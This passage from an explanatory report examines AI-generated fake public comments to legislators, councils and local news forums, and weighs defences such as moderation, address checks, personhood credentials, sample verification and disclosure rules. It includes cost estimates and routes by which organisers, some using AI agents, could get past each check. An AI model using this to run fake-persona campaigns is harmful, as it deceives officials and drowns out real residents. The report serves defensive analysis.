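The gap in reply rates varied by issue. Rates were nearly the same on gun control and health. Machine-written letters had a slightly higher reply rate on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. Their reply rate was about four percentage points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. One legislator became suspicious of a letter that began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter."

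A reply is a weak measure of influence, because an aide can send one without the legislator changing a vote or even reading the letter. The students also wrote their letters on request, so neither set of letters expressed the spontaneous views of constituents. The experiment therefore shows that legislators' offices answered machine-written letters almost as often as competent human imitations of constituent letters.

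No one appears to have repeated the experiment with a recent model or with local officials. Current models would seldom make the Rebecca Johnson mistake, which should narrow the gap. But officials have seen far more AI writing since 2020 and may now be less willing to answer any polished letter, whoever wrote it. A councillor in a small town may also recognise the names of people who write often, which few state legislators can do.

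### Summaries written by language models

Some officials read a summary instead of the comments. The US Department of Health and Human Services has piloted language models to analyse public comments, and California is using AI to sift feedback on how the technology affects jobs.

In *When Models Disagree*, published in May 2026, Najera, Moon and colleagues tested how much the result depends on the model. They gave 1,260 comments on a federal rule about what shops must stock if they accept food benefits to four models, from Google, OpenAI, Meta and the French company Mistral. Each model recorded whether each comment supported the rule and what its main argument was.

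On the first task, the models' labels matched the researchers' own for 93 to 96 percent of a sample of 150 comments. Even that low error rate could matter in a small consultation. If a model misread one of the 20 residents' comments on the bus lane, a 12–8 majority would become 11–9 or 13–7.

The models agreed much less about the arguments. When they could name the themes themselves, each produced between 137 and 237 on average. The researchers then gave them a list of 17 categories that nutrition experts had developed for the same comments.

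| How the four models classified a comment | Own themes | 17 fixed categories |
|---|---|---|
| All chose the same theme | 1.4% | 29.9% |
| Split between two themes | 13.9% | 49.0% |
| Chose three or four different themes | 78.3% | 12.4% |
| Disagreed about support or opposition | 6.3% | 8.7% |

Some of the disagreement in the first column may come from differences in wording, since the result depends on how similar two labels must be to count as the same theme. The fixed list reduced the disagreement, but the models still matched the researchers' choice of category only 41 to 70 percent of the time. Najera and colleagues argue that the list hides disagreement without resolving it, because a comment that makes several points still gets only one label.

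A person also labelled 40 of the comments independently of the models. The person and the models then received each other's labels and could revise their own. The person changed 21 labels, and nine of the new ones framed the comment in a way that no model had. OpenAI's and Google's models each changed nine, always to a framing that another labeller had already used.

One of the 40 was a letter from a trainee dietitian about families in rural Wisconsin who depend on small local shops. The models filed it under access to food or better nutrition, while the human reader took it as a warning that the rule would worsen food insecurity. An official who saw only the label "Improves participant nutrition" would probably think the writer welcomed the rule. The study had only one human reader, so it can't establish which interpretation was right, but it shows how much an official's understanding of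 the comments can depend on who or what sorted them.

Summaries could make fake comments more effective, though the researchers did not study this. If a summary lists residents' concerns without the number of people who raised each one, a single synthetic comment is enough to add a concern to the list. If it includes those numbers, ten synthetic comments about ambulances could easily make ambulances the main concern, because the eight real opponents of the bus lane may have several different complaints. A summary would also leave out the oddities that made people suspicious in the real cases, such as the "sexdemon" email address in North Carolina.

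Links to the original comments help with some of these problems. Yan and colleagues built VoicesView, a tool that summarises residents' comments at council meetings in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Seattle. Each claim in a summary links to the comment behind it and to the recording, so readers can check what the person said.

The tool bases each summary on ten comments. To find them, a language model writes an imaginary comment on the topic, and the software searches for existing comments that resemble it. This method raised the share of relevant results from 49 to 84 percent. With written comments, however, synthetic ones might resemble the imaginary comment more closely than residents' own writing does, and they could make up all ten. This is only a guess, but a council could test it cheaply before buying such a tool.

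### Real residents under suspicion

Much of the AI writing that officials notice probably comes from real people. *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Newport City Council in Wales faces a growing "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints. A senior caseworker for a Labour MP estimates that half of the office's emails involve AI in some form, and finds the AI-assisted ones more tiring to deal with (Sizov, 2026, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами*, a Ukrainian version of a Guardian report).

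If that estimate is typical, AI-sounding prose is a very poor sign of a fake. Suppose a council receives 100 letters, ten from invented residents and 90 from real ones, half of whom used a chatbot. An official who ignored every letter that sounded like AI would discard letters from 45 real residents along with the ten fakes.

Some of the 45 might not have managed a letter on their own, perhaps because they are dyslexic or still learning English. Similar people may be turning up in other public services. The researcher Chris Schmitz examined 84 possible surges in applications and complaints across 11 jurisdictions. For example, Britain's housing ombudsman received 2,600 complaints in 2022 and just over 7,000 last year (Sizov, 2026, *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами*). Schmitz does not say that AI directly caused the increases, but some of the new claims came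 from people with legitimate cases that would otherwise have failed. *Drowning in slop* (Freedman, 2026) points out that governments often make procedures difficult on purpose, to limit demand.

The residents who benefit most from AI's help with writing may also draw the most suspicion. In the essay *Arguing with the Machine*, McCabe, an elected representative, accepts AI as a research tool but refuses to treat "machine-generated political manifestos" as genuine engagement. One of the essay's warning signs is vocabulary that doesn't match the named author's education or background.

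An experiment suggests that AI often creates such a mismatch. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs about political issues and then edit AI-written versions until these reflected their views. About 10,000 other people rated the paragraphs without knowing which ones involved AI. When writers used AI, the odds that readers put them in a higher education category were about five times as high, and the odds that readers took them for native English speakers were about four times as high. McCabe's test would therefore tend to catch people who left school early, while a lawyer could use the same chatbot without arousing suspicion.

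Officials may also apply their suspicion unevenly. Schiff (2026), in *Disagreement driven disengagement*, surveyed local policymakers and found some evidence that they respond more readily through channels they think their supporters use. A councillor who believes that AI-assisted letters come mostly from the other side may be quicker to dismiss them. Doubt about the comments is convenient for whichever side has fewer in its favour, as the solar company in Ohio did, even when the doubt is justified.

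Commentators can wrongly label real people's comments as fake too. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the emails to Southern California's air district as "at least 20,000 AI-generated public comments", although the district has not reached that conclusion. Two people told the district they had sent or authorised an email. If anyone did, their own opinion has been publicly described as AI-generated.

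Fake comments may also harm people who have never used AI. Dylan Plummer of the Sierra Club told Planning Magazine that the more AI comments agencies receive, "the less credible all comments in general will become", and that new safeguards will discourage people from taking part. Kelly Hickler, a planner interviewed for the same article, says online commenting has made it easier for carers, shift workers and people with disabilities to participate. Some of them may stop commenting if they have to provide personal data and fear it will leak. Officials also have to deal with fake audio. According to GovTech, someone submitted an AI-generated audio comment to a city council meeting in Austin, Texas, and one council member said it exposed "a huge flaw in the system".

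Residents' confidence that officials listen is already low. Of the 72 people who tried VoicesView, 72 percent agreed beforehand that public comment leads to better outcomes, but only 28 percent felt that local government heard their own voice. After they read what other residents had said at meetings, the second figure rose to 46 percent, and the share who thought commenters spoke up for issues they cared about rose from 49 to 62 percent. The sample is small and the effect may not last, but the results suggest that people gain some confidence from reading their neighbours' views. They might lose that confidence if they learned that some of the neighbours were invented. Schiff, Schiff and Dietrich (2025) planned an experiment on whether knowing about AI-written letters makes people less inclined to write to politicians, described in *The Second Order Effects of LLMs and Generative AI on Political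 Communication*, but no results appear to be public.

### Mass letters from people who agreed

Suppose an advocacy platform asks 500 real residents a few questions each about the bus lane, as CiviClick says it normally does, and has a language model turn the answers into 500 different letters. Each resident reads their letter and sends it. These are AI-assisted comments from real people, but people still disagree about whether such a campaign is legitimate participation.

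The platforms argue that they help people express opinions they already hold, as paid consultants have long done for developers. Politicians use the technology too. In *The Slop Gap*, Davey (2026) mentions a Downing Street adviser who was photographed editing a speech with ChatGPT, and argues that the public expects a restraint from politicians that it doesn't show itself. It would be odd to let officials answer letters with AI but forbid residents from using it to write them.

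Röttger and colleagues' experiment gives the platforms some support. The writers preferred the AI version to their own paragraph in 63 percent of cases, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better. They had already written their own paragraph, so they were not just avoiding work.

The same experiment also supports the critics. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident. Most writers said they did not want AI to make them look more extreme, but warning them that it might do so did not reliably change how often they edited the text or preferred it. They edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs, usually lightly, which could mean they were satisfied or didn't read carefully. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position did not solve the problem either.

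The distortion was about twice as large when the model worked from only a rating or a few bullet points as when it rewrote a full paragraph. A platform that builds a letter from a few answers resembles the bullet-point case, so its letters may exaggerate how strongly the senders feel, even if every sender agrees with the basic position.

Critics also object to the work such letters create. McCabe complains that a chatbot can produce a 2,500-word rebuttal in thirty seconds, while a legislator who answers it properly may need hours to check its claims. At five minutes each, an official would need about 42 hours to read the 500 letters. Carnegie Endowment quotes Cabaldon's worry that "AI slop drowns out the voices of genuine human citizens". This is a fair criticism of long and inaccurate letters, but less so of a short one that only records a resident's view.

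Platforms could also claim, so far with little evidence, to bring in people who never speak at meetings. Martin and Venugopal found that when California cities ended remote participation after the pandemic, fewer people spoke, but the mix of speakers did not clearly change. Making participation easier may therefore produce more comments without making them more representative. Help with writing could work better than remote access because it addresses difficulty with writing rather than travel. But a platform hired for a campaign has little reason to help residents who disagree with its client.

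The most serious objection is that varied wording hides the organiser. If the residents had all used a published template, like Walk Ride GM's, the council could see that the letters had a common source. A councillor who receives 500 individually worded letters may think that 500 people independently decided to write, and the residents' consent does not correct that impression.

If the residents read and agreed with their letters, the council can reasonably count them as 500 people against the bus lane. But it should not treat the letters as 500 independent complaints, or judge how angry the senders are from the polished prose. It should give weight to a story about a delayed ambulance only if the sender supplied it, and it may have to ask.

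## What can outlets and forums do to protect their discussions?

A newspaper can also ask commenters who they are, though it usually starts with only an email address and a display name. Staff at LexObserver, a local news site in Lexington, Massachusetts, used those details to investigate a group of commenters whose names sounded real but who had made them suspicious, although most of their comments broke no rule. Many of the names did not appear in local public records, emails to several of the addresses bounced, and several aliases shared internet addresses. One person had apparently been posting under many identities for a long time.

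The staff ruled out an AI bot because the writer knew local issues well. Local knowledge is weaker evidence than it used to be, since a knowledgeable resident could have a language model word the comments for each alias. But the checks would have worked either way, because none depended on how the comments were written. A more careful organiser would have used working email accounts and separate internet connections, leaving the staff with only the names to check.

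### Closing the comments

Closing a comment section stops synthetic comments on the outlet's own site and saves the $420 a month it costs to read 2,000 comments. But it also stops real residents from commenting there, and an organiser can follow the discussion elsewhere. Slusher, an editor at the Daily Herald in suburban Chicago, directs readers to the paper's Facebook pages and its letters column. The letters column is safer because an editor prints only a few letters and can phone each writer first.

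Closing comments does the most harm to people who have few other ways to be heard. Joe Sommer, a longtime subscriber to the Columbus Dispatch, told Poynter that the city had already lost several alternative papers and its public access television. He also said local politicians often read the comments.

An outlet can open comments on only some stories. The New York Times opened them on about 24 percent of the articles examined in Rajadesingan's *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (2026), and it typically closes a thread after 24 hours. A small paper could open a few threads a week, when its moderator is working. But planning disputes attract organisers and are also the stories residents most need to discuss.

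### Charging for an account

If only subscribers can comment, each false account costs money. At $10 a month, 50 subscriptions would raise the cost of the 500-comment campaign described earlier from $1,220 to $1,720, or from $180 to $680 if AI agents did most of the work. The organiser could buy just ten subscriptions and post 50 times from each, but readers would then see the same ten names under every story. Payments also leave a record, so a paper might notice if one card paid for all ten.

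A subscription requirement works best against amateurs. A resident planning to spend $13 on the whole campaign would probably notice the extra cost, while a developer with $1 million at stake hardly would. A $1 trial for the first month would remove most of this protection.

Limiting comments to paying subscribers costs the outlet little and may bring in money, but it excludes most of the town, since fewer than one in five Americans pays for news. A discussion about buses, for example, may leave out many of the people who ride them.

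### Reviewing comments before publication

When comments arrive under ten unfamiliar names, pre-moderation lets a moderator investigate before readers assume the names belong to neighbours. On its own, pre-moderation stops only the comments that the moderator recognises as suspicious.

Front Porch Forum, a family-owned company in Vermont, runs about 200 forums, most of them for a single town. Professional moderators review every post before publication, and the company typically publishes the approved posts together once a day. In VTDigger, co-founder Michael Wood-Lewis calls the review a critical part of the model. According to New_ Public's *The Vermont miracle*, the service has 235,000 active members in a state of 270,000 households. It employs 30 people, 12 of them moderators, and sells advertising to local businesses.

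That is one moderator for about 20,000 members. A town of 20,000 people has perhaps 8,500 households, and at the same rate of membership it would need a little over a third of a full-time moderator, which would cost about $1,600 a month at $25 an hour. A single town would find it harder to cover holidays and sick days than a company with 12 moderators.

Publishing once a day also lets the moderator see the day's posts side by side. An average issue might contain about ten, according to Front Porch Forum, so ten more from strangers about a bus lane would be hard to miss. But publishing daily delays the discussion, and the Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper that gave up on its comment section, argued that commenting only works in real time.

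Vermonters seem willing to wait for moderated posts. In *Front Porch Forum*, Stroud, Murray and Graham (2024) surveyed more than 13,000 of the service's members in February 2023 and found that 81 percent felt they could become better-informed citizens on it. Only 26 percent of respondents who used Facebook and 32 percent of those who used Nextdoor felt the same about those platforms. But only about 6 percent of members took part, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to answer. Members' opinions of the service are also little evidence of how many fake neighbours get past its moderators.

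### Slowing down new accounts

Forums that remove fake accounts only after they post can fail to keep up with new ones. Digg, a once-popular site for sharing and voting on links, opened a relaunched version to the public on January 14, 2026, and shut it down two months later. TechSpot reports that the company blamed spammers, AI agents and automated accounts. Digg had banned tens of thousands of accounts and hired outside vendors, but automated accounts kept manipulating posts, comments and votes, according to Chowdhry, in *Digg*. A local forum is a much less attractive target for people promoting websites, so Digg's experience is a poor guide to how many fake accounts a town should expect, but it does show that bans have little effect when accounts are easy to replace.

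A forum can instead make each new account less useful, for example by allowing it only two comments in its first month. The organiser's 50 accounts could then post 100 comments instead of 500, and posting 500 would take 250 accounts. Verifying an account and maintaining its persona costs about $8.60, so the extra 200 accounts would raise the cost of the campaign from $1,220 to about $2,940. If AI agents did most of the work, the cost would rise from $180 to only about $400.

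A waiting period for new accounts can stop a sudden response to a dispute, though it won't stop an organiser who is willing to wait. The computer etiquette blog post *community forum moderation* (2026) describes a forum where a moderator removed a new member's apparently AI-written post, and a group of new accounts then appeared in the member's support. This is an unverified anecdote from an anonymous blog, but a one-week wait would probably have kept those accounts out of the argument.

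Many forum programs include limits on new accounts, so using them costs a small operator almost nothing. These limits are hardest on people who have just moved to the area or who join because something is about to change near their home, such as a new bus lane. Stroud and colleagues found that newer residents valued Front Porch Forum more than longer-term residents did, so making newcomers wait may discourage the people a forum helps most.

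### Checking where people live

Front Porch Forum is open only to people who live or work in the area and to local officials, nonprofits and businesses. A rule like this stops only outsiders who give their real address. Looking up a person's name in public records, as LexObserver did, is a stronger check. It takes perhaps ten minutes, or about $4 of a moderator's time, but the records can miss renters, young people and anyone who has just moved.

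An even stronger check is to mail a card with a code to the address and open the account only when somebody enters the code. Printing and postage might cost $1 per card. An organiser with 50 personas would need access to 50 letterboxes, which a language model can't provide. The card also protects people whose names an organiser has used without permission, because they would receive a code for an account they never requested.

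The check takes several days and excludes people without a stable address. Some residents will also refuse to give a newspaper their address, and someone hiding from a violent former partner would have good reason to refuse.

### Real names and the case for anonymity

Some outlets require commenters to use their real names. The Concord Monitor tried to enforce this by making readers log in through Facebook, because it assumed Facebook could confirm identities better than its own editors could. The Monitor later admitted that people could easily get around the rule with fake accounts, and that it had forced readers who distrusted Facebook to use it. Unless an outlet verifies names, a real-name rule does nothing to stop a synthetic participant, whose persona already has a plausible name.

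From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify people's identities before letting them post, although users could still display a pseudonym. In 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million accounts from one internet company. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, partly because it saw no clear evidence that illegal posts had declined and because users had moved to foreign sites.

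The court was considering abuse and other illegal posts, so its conclusion is only indirect evidence about crowds of fake commenters. An angry person may be willing to post abuse under their own name. Whitelaw recalls a combative commenter at The Times of London who used his real name because he thought it made people more accountable. The paper eventually banned him. An identity check should work better against one person posing as 50, but the Korean theft shows the danger of collecting identity data for such checks.

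Publishing names also silences some residents. A nurse who thinks the local hospital is dangerously short of staff may have no other employer within an hour's drive. A shopkeeper who criticises a councillor may need that councillor's vote on a licence. These people often know things the rest of the town needs to hear, and a local paper with one or two reporters is unlikely to learn them any other way.

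The counterargument is that anonymity protects an invented nurse just as well as a real one. A reasonable compromise is for the outlet to verify the commenter's identity privately and display a pseudonym. If the nurse's comment depends on inside knowledge, a reporter could also confirm the nurse's job before the comment appears.

Commenters who verify their identity privately have to trust the outlet not to reveal it. When The Plain Dealer in Cleveland traced a username to a judge's account, it exposed a possible abuse of office, but a paper could unmask a whistleblower in the same way. An outlet can limit this risk by deleting a resident's address once they have entered the verification code, and keeping only a record that the account passed the check. Private verification is riskier in a neighbourhood group, where the volunteer who checks a nurse's identity may work at the same hospital.

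### Software that judges civility

Some outlets are trying comments again because software can help monitor them. The Denver outlet Westword turned off its comments years ago because it had too few staff. In 2026 it began testing their return, using technology from a company called Arena to help with monitoring.

The best evidence on such software comes from The New York Times, a far larger newsroom, where moderators used to review every comment before publication. In 2017 the paper introduced a system built with Google's Jigsaw unit and trained on its moderators' past decisions. The system estimates how likely a moderator is to reject each comment and sorts the comments by that score. Moderators then read a sample from across the range before deciding what to publish.

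Rajadesingan compared 12 months before the change with the same calendar months four years later, using 79,824 articles and 3.6 million comments. After adjustment for differences such as article length, the share of articles open to comments rose from 12 to 27 percent for contested social issues, such as abortion and gun rights, and from 9 to 25 percent for other topics. The average commenter commented on about 17 percent more articles a month, mostly because the most active commenters became even more active.

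The quality of comments hardly changed. Rajadesingan scored 120,000 published comments on social issues for nine faults, including obscenity, spam and personal attacks. The share of incoherent comments changed the most, rising from 18.69 to 19.86 percent.

The software may not have caused these changes. The paper's subscriber numbers were growing quickly, and the study had no comparison newspaper that kept its old system. Rajadesingan could also see only published comments, so the study can't show how many bad ones moderators stopped. A small outlet has far fewer past moderation decisions to train software on, so it would have to rely on a model that reflects another publication's standards.

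Like Perspective, a system of this kind does little against synthetic participants. It learns from moderators' decisions about whether comments were acceptable, and those records don't show whether the commenters were real people. When a moderator approves a polite comment from an invented neighbour, that comment is added to the training data as another acceptable example.

The software could even make synthetic comments less likely to be noticed. Suppose a local site automatically publishes the 80 percent of its 2,000 monthly comments that score best. The moderator reads only the other 400, which takes a little over three hours instead of the 17 needed to read them all. If the month's 20 synthetic comments are all polite, nobody on the staff may read any of them. But the moderator gains more than 13 hours, enough to look up 80 new commenters at ten minutes each. Whether the software helps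 or harms authenticity depends largely on how the outlet uses that time.

### Rules about AI text

Several forums have tried to restrict AI writing directly. The EA Forum (2026), a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, first asked writers to disclose their use of AI. Some disclosed it unnecessarily, while others posted low-effort AI text and claimed to have edited it substantially. In July 2026 the moderators replaced the rule with automatic labels based on scores from the detector Pangram, which they had found remarkably accurate. This approach may not work as well for local comments, which are usually much shorter than forum posts. Labels also did not reliably protect readers' opinions in the experiment described earlier.

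Enforcing such rules can hurt real people. In *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, Gilbert (2026) describes moderating AskHistorians, a Reddit forum where experts answer questions about history. Members increasingly accuse one another of being AI or using it. The accused are often real experts, including one famous historian, and many are still learning English or have disabilities. The moderators remove public accusations and hear appeals, but Gilbert admits that they have sometimes banned real people and that some of those wrongly flagged have left.

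A narrower rule would avoid some of this harm. In the discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a member of a small hobby site suggests asking people to read, understand and "own" whatever they post. A local forum could also limit each person to one account. Residents could still use a chatbot to improve their wording, and moderators could focus on checking that each account belongs to a real resident.

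### How a personhood credential works

A personhood credential is a digital proof that an account belongs to one real person, without revealing who that person is. Designs differ, but a typical one works as follows.

1. An issuer, such as a government office or a company, checks that the applicant is a real person who does not already have a credential. It might inspect an identity document or scan the person's eye.
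2. The person's phone creates a secret number, *k*. The issuer signs it digitally without seeing it.
3. When the person registers with a newspaper, the phone combines *k* with the site's name, *s*, to calculate a code, *c* = H(*k*, *s*). H is a one-way function, which means that it is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse.
4. The phone sends *c* with a "zero-knowledge proof", which shows mathematically that the code comes from a number the issuer signed, without revealing the number or the signature.
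5. The newspaper checks the proof and refuses the registration if *c* already belongs to another account.

The same person always produces the same code at the same newspaper, so a ban works even if they return under another username. This would have stopped the banned users who returned to the Philadelphia Inquirer's comments later the same day. A different site's name produces a different code, so two sites can't compare codes to find shared members. The nurse could comment without giving the newspaper a name.

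The proof applies to the account and doesn't show who or what wrote the comments. The account's owner can paste in a comment from a chatbot, or approve the login once and let an AI agent post from then on. The owner can also invent a name, because the credential hides the real one. One person could still take part under a single false persona, but could not run ten of them.

An organiser would have to recruit other people to lend their accounts. If 50 credential holders each charged $20 for a month's use, the campaign would cost an extra $1,000. The recruits might also reveal the campaign, as some of the paid actors in New Orleans did. But they could live anywhere, since a basic credential doesn't show where its owner lives.

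A small newspaper would need a credential issuer that its readers trust and commenting software that accepts the credential. The volunteers who run a Facebook group can't add a credential check themselves and would have to wait for Facebook. The system would exclude people without a suitable phone or document, and those who refuse an eye scan. It would also need a way to replace lost credentials, which would give dishonest users a chance to get a second one.

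### What two small operators could afford

A newspaper might have one moderator who works 20 hours a week, or about 87 hours a month. Each month, it might receive 2,000 comments and gain 100 new commenters.

The second operator is a volunteer-run neighbourhood group. A realistic model is the network of 38 town email lists in the Upper Valley of Vermont and New Hampshire. *New nonprofit UVLists to manage 38 town-specific listservs* (Sauchelli, 2026) reports that the lists have about 21,000 subscribers and 75 volunteers, and should cost around $10,000 a year to run. An average list therefore has about 550 subscribers, two volunteers and a budget of $260 a year. The assumed workload is 300 posts and ten new members a month.

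Small civic forums can be fragile even without fake members. Vital Communities, which used to host town listservs, at first gave three days' notice that it would stop supporting them and move users to Front Porch Forum (Sauchelli, 2026, *Supporters fight to save Vital Communities' town listservs*). Volunteers then set up a new nonprofit to take over the lists.

The table assumes 30 seconds to review each comment, ten minutes to look up each newcomer and $1 for each postcard. The time for the last two tasks is a guess.

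| Monthly task | Newspaper | Neighbourhood group |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing everything before publication | 17 hours | 2.5 hours |
| Looking up newcomers | 17 hours | 1.7 hours |
| Sending every newcomer a postcard | $100 | $10 |
| Looking for shared internet addresses | 2 hours | Not possible on Facebook |
| Hearing appeals | 4 hours | 1 hour |
| Total | 40 hours and $100 | About 5 hours and $10 |

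The newspaper can afford all of this. It would cost about $1,100 a month at $25 an hour and take less than half of the moderator's working time. Comments posted overnight or at weekends would have to wait. Whitelaw regrets never enlisting constructive commenters at The Times as volunteer hosts, and a local paper could ask a few regulars to help. They might recognise a suspicious newcomer sooner than the moderator would, but they could be tempted to block people they disagree with.

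Now suppose an organiser tries to register 50 invented residents in the same month. The moderator could look everyone up in public records first and send postcards only to those who don't appear. If the records contain 70 of the 100 real newcomers and none of the invented ones, the moderator sends 80 postcards, 30 to real newcomers and 50 to invented residents. If four-fifths of the real recipients enter their codes, 94 of the 100 real newcomers get accounts. None of the invented residents gets an account unless the organiser can collect their post.

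But an organiser who copied 50 names from the voter roll would get all 50 accounts. Sending a postcard to all 150 applicants would stop this too, but under the same assumption, 20 real residents would give up instead of six. The newspaper could reasonably use the lighter check most of the time and switch to the stricter one when a dispute brings in an unusual number of newcomers.

Accounts that the organiser created before the checks began would still get through. So would ten real supporters who each agree to post a comment that the organiser's language model wrote.

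The neighbourhood group has enough volunteer time for its checks, but postcards would cost $120 a year, almost half as much again as its current budget. It could instead ask a member to vouch for each newcomer. This costs nothing and suits a place where people know one another, but it shuts out those who have just moved there and haven't met anybody.

Ten personas arriving in one month would double the group's usual number of newcomers, and the volunteers would probably notice. Adding two a month would attract much less attention, and the organiser would still have ten after five months. If each member could vouch for only two people a year, the organiser would need five members to vouch for all ten, or could get a few personas in first and use them to vouch for the rest.

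## What can public bodies and the law do?

A council has less freedom than a newspaper to turn commenters away, because residents have a right to address it. But most written comments to a council come with a name and contact details, so staff can contact the people named and ask whether they sent the comments.

### Checking a sample of senders

In an afternoon, one person can contact all the senders of 30 emails about a bus lane, but when 20,000 emails arrive, staff have to contact a random sample instead. The South Coast air district contacted 172 people about the emails opposing its heater rules. Five replied, and three of them denied sending the emails.

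That suggests 60 percent of the emails were false, but five replies are too few to rule out a much lower or higher share. If the true share were 15 percent, three or more of the five replies would be denials about one time in 40. If it were 95 percent, three or fewer would be denials about as often. Statisticians usually treat any share between those two as compatible with the result, so anywhere from 1,000 to 17,000 of the 20,000 emails could be genuine.

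To estimate a share *p* to within a margin *e*, with the usual 95 percent confidence, a public body needs about this many replies:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

The number of replies needed is largest when *p* is one half, so that is the safe value to plan with. A margin of five percentage points then requires 385 replies, and a margin of ten points requires 97. At the district's reply rate, getting 385 replies would mean writing to more than 13,000 people.

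The formula also assumes that people who reply resemble those who don't. Someone whose name was misused may be angry enough to reply, or may mistake an unexpected message from an air quality agency for a scam. Without any assumption about the 167 people who didn't reply, the district knew only that between 3 and 170 of its 172 emails were false. Getting replies from a larger share of people would solve this problem, but writing to more people wouldn't.

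Phoning seems to work better. *Ohio Oil and Gas Land Management Commission must remove deceptive letters* (Becker, Grim and colleagues, 2024) describes how volunteers from Save Ohio Parks checked 1,100 comments in favour of fracking in state parks. They called more than 800 of the people named and reached 107, a response rate over four times the district's. Of these, 101 denied sending the comment (94 percent, with a plausible range of 88 to 98 percent), two confirmed it and four couldn't remember. A neutral body should have made the calls, because the volunteers opposed fracking, but it would take an extreme bias to produce a result this one-sided. At five minutes a call and the $25 hourly wage used earlier, the calls would cost a council about $1,700.

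A small council that only wants to know whether it has a serious problem can ask 59 randomly chosen senders to confirm their comments. If all 59 do, the share of false comments is very probably below 5 percent, because a higher share would produce that result less than one time in 20.

These checks work best when someone has used real people's names. An organiser who invents residents and controls their email accounts can confirm every message, so staff should also try a postal address or phone number they have found independently. Checking a sample lets officials discount the total, but it doesn't show which of the unchecked comments are false, so they can't use it to decide which of those to delete.

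People who discover a comment in their name need a way to disown it. The Administrative Conference advises federal agencies to let them ask the agency to remove the comment or take their name off it. In Ohio, according to Becker and colleagues, the commission's chair declined to take down the disputed comments, which displayed people's addresses and phone numbers, and told the campaigners to contact the attorney general.

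### Confirming every comment

A council can automatically email every commenter a link and count each comment only after someone clicks it, instead of checking a sample of commenters. This costs almost nothing and alerts people whose real addresses an organiser has used without their knowledge.

The more information a council asks commenters to provide, the more residents it will deter from commenting. Nader Afzalan, a Berkeley professor who studies technology and community feedback, suggested to Planning Magazine that agencies ask for a ZIP code or ask about the person's stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle regularly. Afzalan also suggested letting people comment anonymously once the agency has validated them. Residents can easily provide a ZIP code, but an organiser can look one up in seconds. The personhood credentials described earlier would be a much stronger check, though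 few residents are likely to have one.

Even a simple confirmation link can do as much harm as good. Suppose 200 residents and 20 invented ones comment on the bus lane, and a tenth of the residents never see the confirmation email. If the council ignores unconfirmed comments, it discards comments from 20 real residents along with the 20 fake ones. It would do better to keep every comment on file, consider the reasons given in each, and report the confirmed and unconfirmed totals separately.

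### Asking who organised a campaign

A confirmation link doesn't reveal who sponsored a comment. If 500 residents agree to send letters written by a developer's consultant, all 500 will click the link. Klink, the consultant behind the Southern California emails, did not answer the Los Angeles Times' questions about who paid for them or how much they cost, according to the article Government Technology republished.

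A public body could ask anyone paid to collect comments to name the client, supply the template or the questions put to residents, and explain how each sender agreed to have a comment sent. Staff could then tell councillors that 500 of the letters came from one campaign. This would add paperwork for the firm but not for residents.

The client may itself be a front, so the form should also ask for its main funders. Knowing that the Common Sense Coalition had organised the Bay Area emails would have been of little use to board members unless they also knew who backed it. Deciding which campaigns to cover is also hard. A $5,000 spending threshold would exempt a residents' association that prints some leaflets, but also the $1,220 campaign described earlier. A duty that applies whenever somebody is paid to gather comments would fit better, although it still wouldn't cover a resident who runs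 50 personas in their spare time.

Dishonest organisers may lie on the form, but investigators might find it easier to prove that a firm concealed its client than that a language model wrote its emails.

### Reasons, surveys and panels

Officials can also give less weight to the number of comments they receive. OK Energy Today's *Fraud, Falsified Public Documents at Center of Ohio State Parks Fracking Proposal* (2023) reports that the commission's chair knew about unauthorised comments but did not think they addressed the commission's legal criteria. If so, 1,100 identical letters deserved no more weight than one. But Ohio law also required the commission to consider any comments from residents, which is hard to do without knowing whether residents sent them.

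For a bus lane proposal, staff could publish a list of the arguments with a finding on each. Ten synthetic comments about ambulances would add one entry to the list, and the ambulance service could answer it. This works less well for personal testimony, which staff would have to check with the witness. It may also come too late if it is done only at the final stage. Kowalski reports that Ohio's siting board deferred to local governments when it refused the Crossroads solar farm. If false comments had already influenced township trustees, the board could not have undone that by weighing only the arguments.

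Councillors who want to know how many residents support the lane can survey a random sample. Suppose a town of 20,000 sends a survey to 2,000 residents and a fifth of them reply. The 400 answers give a margin of error of about five percentage points, and at an assumed $2 each for printing and postage, the survey costs $4,000. Invented residents can't take part because the council chooses whom to ask. An organiser who recruited 50 real residents could expect about five of them to receive the survey, and even if all five replied, they would make up just over 1 percent of the answers.

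Surveys have their own weaknesses. People who care about buses may be more likely to reply, and a survey will not reveal a school entrance that the planners forgot. But planners can use a survey to ask how strongly people feel, which would replace some of the information that handwritten letters used to provide.

A council can go further by holding a citizens' panel. It selects perhaps 30 residents at random, pays them to attend several sessions, and lets them question engineers and people on both sides before they make a recommendation. A panel of 30 is too small to serve as an opinion poll, since the margin of error would be about 18 points, but it shows what residents conclude after hearing the evidence. Paying members $150 a day for two days would cost $9,000, not including staff and rooms. That is too much for a decision about most bus lanes but reasonable for one about a power plant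 or several hundred homes.

### Using people's names without consent

Procedures can limit the influence of fake comments, but they don't punish anyone. A law has to specify what the organiser did wrong, and that differs between campaigns. An organiser may use a real person's name without consent, pass off software as a person, or conceal who is paying. The pipeline emails in North Carolina raised questions about consent, but nobody has shown that AI wrote them, so a law that dealt only with bots might not have covered them.

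Ohio's rule about names grew out of the state parks case. The 1,100 comments had arrived in five batches, each time-stamped within a single minute. Becker and colleagues write that the comments came from Consumer Energy Alliance, a Houston public relations firm for the oil and gas industry, and that the attorney general, Dave Yost, confirmed that the firm had collected people's details for a different purpose. Yost's office closed the investigation with a stern letter and no penalty, then proposed a new rule.

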